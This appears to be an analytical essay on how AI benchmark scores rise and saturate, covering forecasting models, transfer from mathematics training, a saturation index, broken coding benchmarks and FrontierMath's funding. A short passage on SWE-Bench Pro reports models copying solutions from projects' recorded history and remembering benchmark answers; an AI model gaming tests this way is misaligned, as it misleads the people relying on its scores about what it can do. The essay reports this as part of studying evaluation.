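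To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each benchmark and predicted its size. Their average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat, since they already knew that every record had fallen. A version of the model in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 10.8%, so the data show that returns diminish but not the exact pattern.

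The model is less useful for predicting when a record will be broken. It counts records instead of months or hours of work, so it predicts the same size for the next gain whether that gain comes next week or in five years. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla added a separate formula for the time between records, and the combination beat a forecast of no change over eight weeks. They didn't try this for AI benchmarks, where the timing depends heavily on whether anyone is working on the test.

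They ruled out one simple theory of effort. Suppose every attempt is a random draw from the same distribution, and a record falls when a draw beats all the earlier ones. A record in the top 10% takes about ten attempts to beat. The next record will be around the top 5%, which takes about twenty. At a constant rate of attempts, the time between records would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each new record. In the real data, the gaps are roughly constant or grow slowly. Either the number of attempts was rising extremely fast, or later attempts were better than earlier ones. The second explanation is more plausible, because a team working in 2021 had better models and methods than a team working in 2017.

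### How unlikely are sudden jumps?

Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely but can't be ruled out. They estimated that gains ten times the usual size occur at most once in fifty improvements.

Seven months after Erdil and Sevilla's data ended, Minerva produced the jump on MATH that surprised forecasters. It was a gain of 2.6 in log-odds, about twelve times the typical first gain of 0.21. Under their model, with the variation they found, a first gain that large has a probability of about 1.6%. That isn't strong evidence against the model, because gains that rare should occur several times among hundreds of benchmarks, and people remember MATH because of the jump. But a forecaster who assumed that MATH would follow the average benchmark would have been badly wrong, as would one who assumed the same of ARC-AGI-2, where the top contest score rose from 24% to 91%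 in a year.

The model also cannot represent a lasting change of pace. Erdil and Sevilla saw such changes in a few speedruns and left them for later work. AI progress has since had at least one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Individual AI models can also be ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

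Some apparent jumps in progress come from how a test is scored. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, which counts as a failure on an all-or-nothing test.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows how accuracy on each part of a task affects the overall score. If a task has *k* independent parts and a model gets each one right with probability *s*, it gets the whole task right with probability *s*<sup>*k*</sup>. With 32 parts, raising *s* from 95% to 99% raises the score from 19% to 72%. A forecaster who can see the results for individual parts would find that increase much less surprising than one who sees only the final score.

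Jumps in scores may well be rare on the average benchmark, as Erdil and Sevilla concluded, but they seem more likely on a test that requires many correct steps in a row or that few capable teams have tried.

### What a flat curve can mean

Ott and colleagues sorted the histories of records by shape. They used 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks have several measures, and included only curves with at least five results over at least a year. A clustering program found three groups:

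| Shape | Curves | Share | Example of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early plateau | 378 | 35% | UCF101, a set of short videos of human actions |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, a test of classifying proteins |

According to Ott and colleagues, scores can plateau early because methods stop improving, researchers lose interest, or scores reach the benchmark's maximum. The clustering can't distinguish these causes, partly because the team rescaled every curve so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest 1. A benchmark stuck at 30% and one that reached 98% can therefore produce identical curves.

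The original scores would show which benchmarks had reached their ceiling, but not whether anyone had tried to raise scores on the others. Someone may also have beaten a record that still looks unbroken, since Papers With Code included only about a third of record-setting papers.

Paper counts often miss failed attempts, because researchers have little reason to publish a method that scored below the record. Even when such results are published, Ott and colleagues' yearly map of language benchmarks groups benchmarks that have new results but no new record with those that have no new results at all.

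A better check is to run a current model on the benchmark. The Minerva team's test of an existing OpenAI model showed that MATH scores had stayed flat partly because of a lack of attempts to raise them. If good models with sensible prompts can't beat an old record, the problem is more likely to be technically hard.

Ott and colleagues found no regular pattern in when bursts occurred. One reason is that methods move between fields. Researchers first applied image-recognition networks to text, and later applied the transformer, a design from language research, to images. Scores on a benchmark can therefore jump because of work by people who had never heard of it. Large gains on language benchmarks clustered around 2018 and 2019, which also suggests a common cause.

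### How general progress changes the value of effort

General progress can make the same work worth more points. Suppose a team has a technique that improves the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5, whatever model it uses:

| Score without the technique | Score with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 points |

If a new general model raises the starting score from 5% to 50%, a team gains four times as many points for the same effort. If the next model raises it to 95%, most of that benefit disappears. Because scores have a floor and a ceiling, work tends to add the most points in the middle of the range, though real techniques don't have exactly the same effect at every level.

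The difference is even greater for reinforcement learning, because a model can learn only from its own successes. Suppose a model tries each practice problem 64 times and gets a reward only for a correct answer. If it succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, a problem has a 6% chance of producing at least one success. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance is 96%. Training that barely raises a benchmark score this year may therefore work well next year, after a modest improvement in the underlying model.

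General progress can also make experiments cheaper. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a model that matches GPT-2 now costs 600 times less to train than GPT-2 did. Willison describes how OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each. It didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve, so the average cost per success could be much higher. Still, many people can afford to try a famous problem at that price.

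Teams are more likely to work on a benchmark when recent progress makes success seem possible. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI says his team began preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad only a few months beforehand, because its results had improved a lot and "we felt like we had a shot." The Olympiad had been just as prestigious a year earlier, but the team now rated its chances higher.

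Something similar seems to have happened with MATH after Minerva. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared its model with six other families of open models that teams had trained specially for mathematics. Several were versions of Meta's Llama 2. Minerva had shown that high scores were possible, and open models let small teams try for them without paying for the original training. We can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

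General progress can also make targeted work unnecessary. OpenAI won its Olympiad gold with a general language model, and its researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (quoted in IntuitionLabs' *AI Reasoning*). OpenAI has an interest in presenting the result as a sign of general ability, and it did have a team devoted to mathematics. But if Tworek's description is right, general progress both led the team to try and accounts for most of the result.

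The faster general models improve, the sooner rivals catch up with a laboratory that has worked specifically on a benchmark. If a month of such work puts a laboratory four points ahead and new general models gain half a point a month, rivals catch up in eight months without special effort. If new models gain two points a month, the lead lasts two months, and a laboratory that releases its model late may never have a lead to announce. On 5 November 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, according to Globaia. METR acknowledged that the public must rely heavily on its judgement. If other laboratories have accelerated by as much, a lead of a given size now lasts about half as long.

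Some targeted work stays useful even when progress is faster, because a laboratory can reuse its practice problems and graders with the next model. Companies' specialities also persist. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general level would suggest, and worse at mathematics. These differences shouldn't have lasted so long if general progress quickly erased them. The gap in mathematics may now be closing, as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level.

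### From mathematics benchmarks to reasoning models

Work aimed at a benchmark can also speed up general progress, and DeepSeekMath is one example. The team wanted a small open model that was good at mathematics, so they trained one with 7 billion parameters on mathematical text and worked solutions, and then used reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. This last stage raised the model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to the 52.9% the team listed for GPT-4.

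Seven months later, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, so DeepSeekMath's score soon stopped mattering. The training method lasted much longer. Reinforcement learning has to judge whether an answer is better or worse than the model's usual standard. The common method at the time trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate that standard. The DeepSeekMath team replaced it with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which has the model answer each question many times and uses the average reward. If answer *i* receives a reward of *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

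advantage of answer *i* = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 16 of 64 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 while a wrong one scores 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because GRPO doesn't need the second model, it uses much less memory and computation.

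Nothing in the formula is specific to mathematics. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates. The early version, R1-Zero, learned from rules that checked its answers and their format. It reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The team added conversational examples and material that didn't involve reasoning, then finished with another round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes another use of GRPO in SWE-RL, which rewarded a model for proposing software repairs similar to the real ones. The model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

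This is good evidence that work on mathematics benchmarks contributed to reasoning models, but the models might have appeared without it. Programs can check both code and mathematical answers, so researchers could have developed GRPO on programming tasks. OpenAI also released o1 several months before R1 came out, and has published little about how it trained o1. The mathematics benchmarks probably made the work easier by providing thousands of problems with checkable answers and a clear measure of success.

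OpenAI expects its work in mathematics to spread in the same way. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck says the company's training methods are general and should lead to progress in other sciences. He compares training models on mathematics to teaching it to students, most of whom will never write proofs but will learn to think logically.

Reasoning models seem to have accelerated AI progress, but perhaps not in every area. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures. Those three consist largely of mathematics and programming, which laboratories had targeted and which software can grade. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for this measure,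 so it could have missed a real acceleration.

### Does practice at mathematics improve other skills?

Bubeck's comparison with students assumes that a model trained on mathematics gets better at other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. These models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate solutions written by a larger model, while the other attempted the problems itself and was rewarded for correct answers.

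Imitation improved the model's mathematics but damaged other skills. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. Reinforcement learning raised scores on all 12 benchmarks, including those unrelated to mathematics. The team found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did, which may be why the model kept its other skills.

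More recent work is less encouraging. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same collection of problems for reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model and on Google's Gemma 3. This table gives scores before and after training:

| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% → 87.8% | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
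| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% → 40.6% | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% → 57.7% | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% → 65.4% | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% → 70.0% | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

The same practice can help one model and harm another. Both teams found that Qwen improved at programming, science and planning, though Cheng and colleagues found smaller gains. Gemma barely improved at programming and got worse at science and planning. But on a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

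The planning results show how much a measured gain depends on the starting score. The two teams measured nearly the same score after training, but their scores for the untrained Qwen model differed by almost 44 points. The untrained model may have been able to solve many of these problems but failed to present its answers in the form that Huan and colleagues' test required. If so, most of their 55-point gain would come from presenting answers in that form. The low starting score also affects their summary measure of transfer, because that measure averages percentage gains. Planning accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gain it gives for reasoning outside mathematics.

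Transfer seems to be stronger in the other direction, from other subjects to mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller Qwen model separately on 5,000 problems from each of four subjects:

| Training problems | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on GPQA (science) | Gain on logic test | Gain on puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
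| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic problems raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as mathematics problems did. Mathematics problems raised scores in the other subjects much less. Even the 9-point gain in science, from 10.7% to 19.6%, is doubtful, because the questions had four options and guessing would score 25%. The model had probably become better at giving an answer in the right form.

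Yang and colleagues think that Qwen had been trained on so much mathematics that almost any practice could help it use what it had learned. An older Qwen model had memorised many MATH-500 questions, and if this one had too, practice may also have helped it recall them. In either case, a rise in MATH scores may come from training that had little to do with mathematics, and it doesn't imply that the model has improved as much at logic or science.

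Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training, on 240 questions. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 answers, though it might have appeared in a larger sample. Training seems mostly to have made the model choose some of its existing approaches more often. Whether that helps or hurts on another benchmark depends on whether the same approaches work there.

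Training a model on one skill can also weaken another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. The DeepSeekMath team found a larger loss when they trained a small model on code and then on mathematical text. Its score on MMLU rose from 25.0% to 36.2%, partly because MMLU includes mathematics, but its score on a set of basic programming problems fell from 40.0% to 17.0%. When they mixed the code and mathematics from the start, the model scored 39.4% on the programming problems and 33.5% on MMLU. A laboratory that wants to raise its mathematics scores can therefore avoid much of the damage, but it has to keep training the model on other skills at the same time.

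## What happens to attention as scores near the ceiling

As the top scores on a benchmark bunch together, a laboratory gains less from raising its own. One more point no longer puts it clearly ahead of its rivals, and its researchers can no longer use the score to choose between two versions of a model. To find out how common this is and what causes it, Akhtar and colleagues calculated a saturation index from the five best scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks.

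### How the saturation index works

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. If the two models answer fractions *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> of the questions correctly, the standard error of the difference is roughly

SE = √{[*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)] / *m*}.

Here *m* is the effective number of questions, for which the team used the square root of the real number. The index is then

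*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / SE

index = *e*<sup>−*R*²</sup>.

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise, and an index near 0 means the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

On a benchmark with 500 questions, *m* is about 22.4. If the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 95%, the standard error is 5.9 points, *R* is 0.34 and the index is 0.89. If the best model scores 60% and the fifth-best 30%, the standard error is 14.2 points, *R* is 2.11 and the index is 0.01.

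The team's definition of saturation also requires scores to be near the ceiling, but the formula leaves this out. Top scores of 60% and 58% would give an index of 0.98, higher than the index for 97% and 95%. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe that case as stagnation, but the index alone doesn't distinguish it from a solved test.

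The team used the square root to keep a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions from dominating the results, but this choice also changes the index a lot. If *m* were the full 500, the index for scores of 97% and 95% would fall from 0.89 to 0.07. When the team recalculated the index using the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare benchmarks, but a poor way to count how many are saturated.

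### Do popular benchmarks saturate faster?

The team classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. The most consistent predictors were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Saturation rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was weak and not statistically significant on its own. Age was a more consistent predictor when the team put many properties into one statistical model.

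The result for test size is partly built into the formula. If a benchmark had 50,000 questions instead of 500 and the top scores were still 97% and 95%, its index would be 0.31 instead of 0.89. This is reasonable because a larger test measures small differences better, but it makes the link between size and saturation weak evidence of how developers behave.

Attention seemed to matter less than one might expect. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but they were also older. After the team controlled for age, saturation was not significantly correlated with citations (correlation of 0.22, *p* = 0.12), the number of company reports that mentioned a benchmark (0.05, *p* = 0.73), or the growth in citations (0.13, *p* = 0.37).

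Effort may still saturate benchmarks. With so few benchmarks, a rough 95% interval for the citation result runs from slightly below zero to about 0.45, so a moderate link is quite possible. The team also drew most of its sample from benchmarks that had appeared in at least five company reports, so it was mostly comparing popular benchmarks with very popular ones. The sample includes few neglected benchmarks, which would show what happens without attention.

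Controlling for age may also remove some of the effect the team was looking for. People have had ten years to work on a ten-year-old benchmark, and a statistical model can attribute the effect of that work to age. Separately, if companies stop reporting a benchmark once it saturates, the most saturated benchmarks will have fewer mentions in company reports than they otherwise would, which hides any tendency for attention to cause saturation.

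Akhtar and colleagues think older benchmarks are more saturated because developers repeatedly optimise their models for the same fixed target, though they acknowledge their data can't establish this. A simpler explanation is that general progress has had more time to raise scores on older benchmarks. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute saturation to both better models and the likely presence of test questions in training data. All of these would make older tests more saturated, so a forecaster can't tell from the age trend how much of the rise in scores came from targeted effort.

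The study also found no sign that keeping test questions private helps a benchmark last, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so it had little chance of detecting a benefit. Even if all four had been unsaturated, that would have been weak evidence, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of the same age. One of the team's examples was ARC-AGI, which was still unsaturated years after its release in 2019. That example is now out of date, because in the tables OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the five models with results on the original ARC-AGI all scored between 97.5% and 98.5%.

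### Why saturated benchmarks stay in use

Those tables also include GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, on which six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. OpenAI could hardly have expected readers to learn much from these differences. But a familiar test lets readers compare a new model with older ones, and if it were left out, they might wonder whether the score had dropped. It is also cheap to run, since the questions are short and a program can grade the answers.

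A company can also keep using an old benchmark, without trying to set a record on it, to check that a change hasn't damaged its model. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, compare this with the routine tests that programmers run after changing their software. If a model's MMLU score falls by 20 points after a change to its training data, something has gone wrong, even though the best models solved MMLU long ago. A saturated test works well for this because a model that is working properly should get nearly all of it right.

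MATH stayed popular with open-source developers after most closed-model developers had dropped it, partly because a test that no longer separates the best models may still separate weaker ones. For example, someone training a small model on a university budget can still learn something from a score of 60%.

A benchmark can stay in use despite known faults. Epoch AI's page for *SWE-bench Verified* labels the test "Flawed" but still provides results from the 484 of 500 problems that run properly on Epoch AI's machines. Removing the page would leave readers unable to compare new results with those of earlier models.

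How often a benchmark is mentioned is a poor guide to whether anyone is still trying to improve the record score on it. Forecasters would learn more from which benchmarks companies put in the first paragraph of an announcement than from which ones appear in the tables.

### Mathematics after MATH

In mathematics, developers first moved from MATH to MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had kept for testing. MATH-500 has a tenth as many problems as the full test, so it costs a tenth as much to run but is worse at measuring small differences. In the data of Akhtar and colleagues, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five questions, and the index was 0.92.

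OpenAI had already turned to a harder exam. Its 2024 announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, also gave results on AIME, an American high-school maths competition. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of that year's problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

AIME's organisers write new problems every year, so a test from this February can't be in the training data of a model from last autumn. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading trivial. But a year's two exams contain only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that scores 95% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and a gap of one or two problems between rival models could easily be luck.

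FrontierMath approached saturation sooner than expected. When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. By the time GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50%, the benchmark's creators expected saturation within a year or two, according to the HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part. In a quotation included in OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham called it the "end of one era, start of another."

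OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" Tier 4, but rivals still had room to improve. Astra solved all but one of the test's 41 private problems, a score of 97.6%. The lowest-scoring of the five models in OpenAI's table solved 30, or 73.2%. Those two scores give a saturation index of only about 0.18. OpenAI could no longer learn much about its next model from the benchmark, but other companies could still use it to measure how far behind they were. A single leader reaches the ceiling before the other companies do, so the incentive to work on the test probably disappears at different times for different companies.

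By then neither MATH nor AIME appeared in the announcement's table of academic tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 was the only benchmark there devoted to mathematics.

Epoch AI had started work on successors before scores on Tier 4 neared the ceiling. In January 2026 it released a pilot version of a benchmark made of problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes it as a way to put AI's first few results on open problems in context). A second benchmark of open problems followed in September, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. It uses 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of up to $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68 problems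 (3%).

Problems like these can't have answers in the training data when the test begins, because nobody has solved them. Once a solution is published, models trained afterwards may have memorised it, so the problem is no longer a reliable test. This applies even if a mathematician solved it by hand.

### How OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and later argued publicly against using it. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

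In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

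They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Usually the hidden tests required a detail that the bug report didn't mention. One task was to make a diagram tool recognise a particular kind of Python annotation. The tests try to import a function called get_annotation, so a model that solves the problem but gives its function another name will fail.

Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them, the ceiling would be about 84%, only three points above the record. The faults may explain why the record fell short of forecasts for the end of 2025, although Epoch AI had thought faulty questions an unlikely cause.

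The ceiling isn't completely firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that the bug report didn't require and that it remembered from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some bug reports or repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

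Near the ceiling, a laboratory could raise its score mainly by having a model that remembered more of the answers. OpenAI may also have been glad to drop a test on which progress had slowed, but it published its evidence and included its own models in the criticism.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, presented an audit of the entire test that had found 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable for much the same reasons. The author had reported this to the benchmark's makers and received no answer.

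OpenAI came to agree in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept an incomplete repair. Models may have passed others by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

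The coding table in the Astra announcement two months later contained neither version of SWE-bench. It included Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the best score was 57.9%.

In both cases people looked hardest for faults after scores had become high. When the best model solves 20% of a test, faulty questions are a small part of what it gets wrong, so few people will pay engineers to find them. At 80%, they may be most of the questions it still gets wrong. The same thing happened to FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and by June it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists all the changes). A benchmark near its ceiling may therefore get as much work as before, but the work goes into repairing the test instead of raising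 scores.

### Stricter scoring

Changing how a saturated test is scored can sometimes make it useful again. For example, if two models both score 97% on an exam when they get one try at each question, the exam's makers could give credit only for questions that a model answers correctly five times in a row.

Suppose two models both score 97% on a benchmark, and the benchmark then starts giving credit for a question only if a model answers it correctly five times in a row. If the first model always fails the same 3% of questions and always passes the others, its score will stay at 97%. If the second has an independent 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, its score will fall to about 86% (0.97<sup>5</sup>). The models are now 11 points apart without the addition of harder questions, and the second has room to improve again.

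Consistency matters to anyone who wants to use a model without checking all its work. El Filali and Bedar argue that an agent that succeeds once and then fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high. Companies that sell such agents have a commercial reason to make them more consistent, so stricter scoring may attract new effort to an old set of questions.

Stricter scoring has drawbacks. Five tries on every question cost five times as much as one, and writing altered versions takes work. The new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so the main advantage of keeping a familiar test is partly lost. Making the scoring stricter can also work only so many times, since models will eventually become consistent too.

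### Is it still worth making new benchmarks?

In May 2026 three members of Epoch AI debated on its podcast whether benchmarks were doomed. Anson Ho put the pessimists' case that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two, while the cost of making one has reached millions of dollars. If a test takes six months to build, models may have solved it by the time it is finished.

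This had just happened to Tom Adamczewski, another of the speakers. He was developing MirrorCode, a programming benchmark by Epoch AI and METR. In each task, a model receives the documentation for an existing program and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. Adamczewski had intended the tasks to be very hard, but before the benchmark was released, models could already solve many of the ones he had made early in the project.

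The hardest task that a model had definitely completed involved a program of about 16,000 lines that converts a simple text format into web pages. Adamczewski guessed that a skilled engineer without AI would need several weeks for it, though he had no data. Models hadn't completed the largest tasks, based on programs of around 100,000 lines, even when allowed up to a billion tokens. He thought they probably would with more tokens.

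Adamczewski and Burnham were nevertheless optimistic. Adamczewski argued that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so people should be willing to pay more to find out. If every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would be in an excellent position. Burnham suggested comparing the cost of benchmarks with the revenue of AI companies, which has also grown enormously.

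They make benchmarks for a living, so they could be expected to think benchmarks are worth the money, but they had some good evidence. GPQA came out in late 2023, before current reasoning models existed, and by Burnham's account it saturated only in the winter of 2025. Its makers had paid experts to write questions and try to answer one another's. Simpler mathematics tests from the same period had saturated as soon as o1 appeared. Paying for more careful work can therefore make a benchmark last longer, though two years is still not very long.

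Burnham also thought that a benchmark saturated on the day of its release could be useful, because it would replace a vague impression of progress with a number. Such a benchmark helps someone who wants to know what AI can do today, but it is much less helpful to a forecaster, who needs scores from several models over time to see how fast they are rising, because a test that goes straight to 100% shows no trend.

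The optimists advise working faster and in smaller steps. A team can try a few sample tasks on current models before it spends six months on the rest, and abandon the project if the models pass. It can also hire more people to write tasks in parallel. AI helps too. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that it had doubled his speed. It has been less useful for deciding which tasks to include. Burnham hadn't been impressed by the open mathematics problems that models suggested.

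Starting with a very hard test also helps. El Filali and Bedar recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark is released. They also report the view of Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, that a test is dead if those models already score 80% on it. Press even suggests making questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. That would delay saturation, but a benchmark on which every model scores zero can't separate them or show researchers whether their work is helping. Such feedback is one of the things that draws researchers to a test.

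Reasoning benchmarks have usually consisted of written questions that are easy to grade and that a human expert could answer within several hours. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham argues that this approach is finished and that the makers of new, harder tests will have to give up at least one of these features.

Benchmark makers could use pictures. At a staff gathering, Burnham's colleagues photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the instructions each part first appeared. The best models got about 40%. The test took little time or money to make, so not every useful benchmark costs millions. Other options are more expensive, because very long tasks take a lot of computing power and work with no single right answer needs human judges. Burnham's example of using existing judges is the 2025 International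 Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same rules as the students' solutions.

The last option is to set tasks beyond human ability, such as open mathematics problems or making a program run as fast as possible. Many optimisation tasks have no fixed maximum score, so they can't saturate in the usual way. Progress on them could still stop if people lost interest.

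The optimists seem right that AI still can't do plenty of tasks, and that some organisations can afford to turn these into tests. But the pessimists are right that each test will probably be useful for less time. Anyone who wants to follow progress over five years will have to combine results from several short-lived benchmarks and guess how much effort organisations put into raising scores on each.

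### Who pays for the replacements

A small university group made MATH largely by collecting existing competition problems. FrontierMath needed hundreds of new problems from professional mathematicians, and most of the money came from OpenAI, which wanted to do well on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form its core. OpenAI can see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI can test any company's models, but it can't give the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

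The public didn't know about OpenAI's involvement when FrontierMath came out in November 2024. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it and asked before the launch, but didn't receive permission until just ahead of the announcement of o3. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or that OpenAI had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement either, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with them and promised to disclose such arrangements from the start.

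The complaint was partly that OpenAI had announced a record on a test it had paid for and could read, while its rivals had no such access. Even if OpenAI never trained a model on the problems, its researchers could have looked at them to decide which areas of mathematics needed more practice material. Some contributors might have refused to take part, or asked for different terms, if they had known about OpenAI's funding and access.

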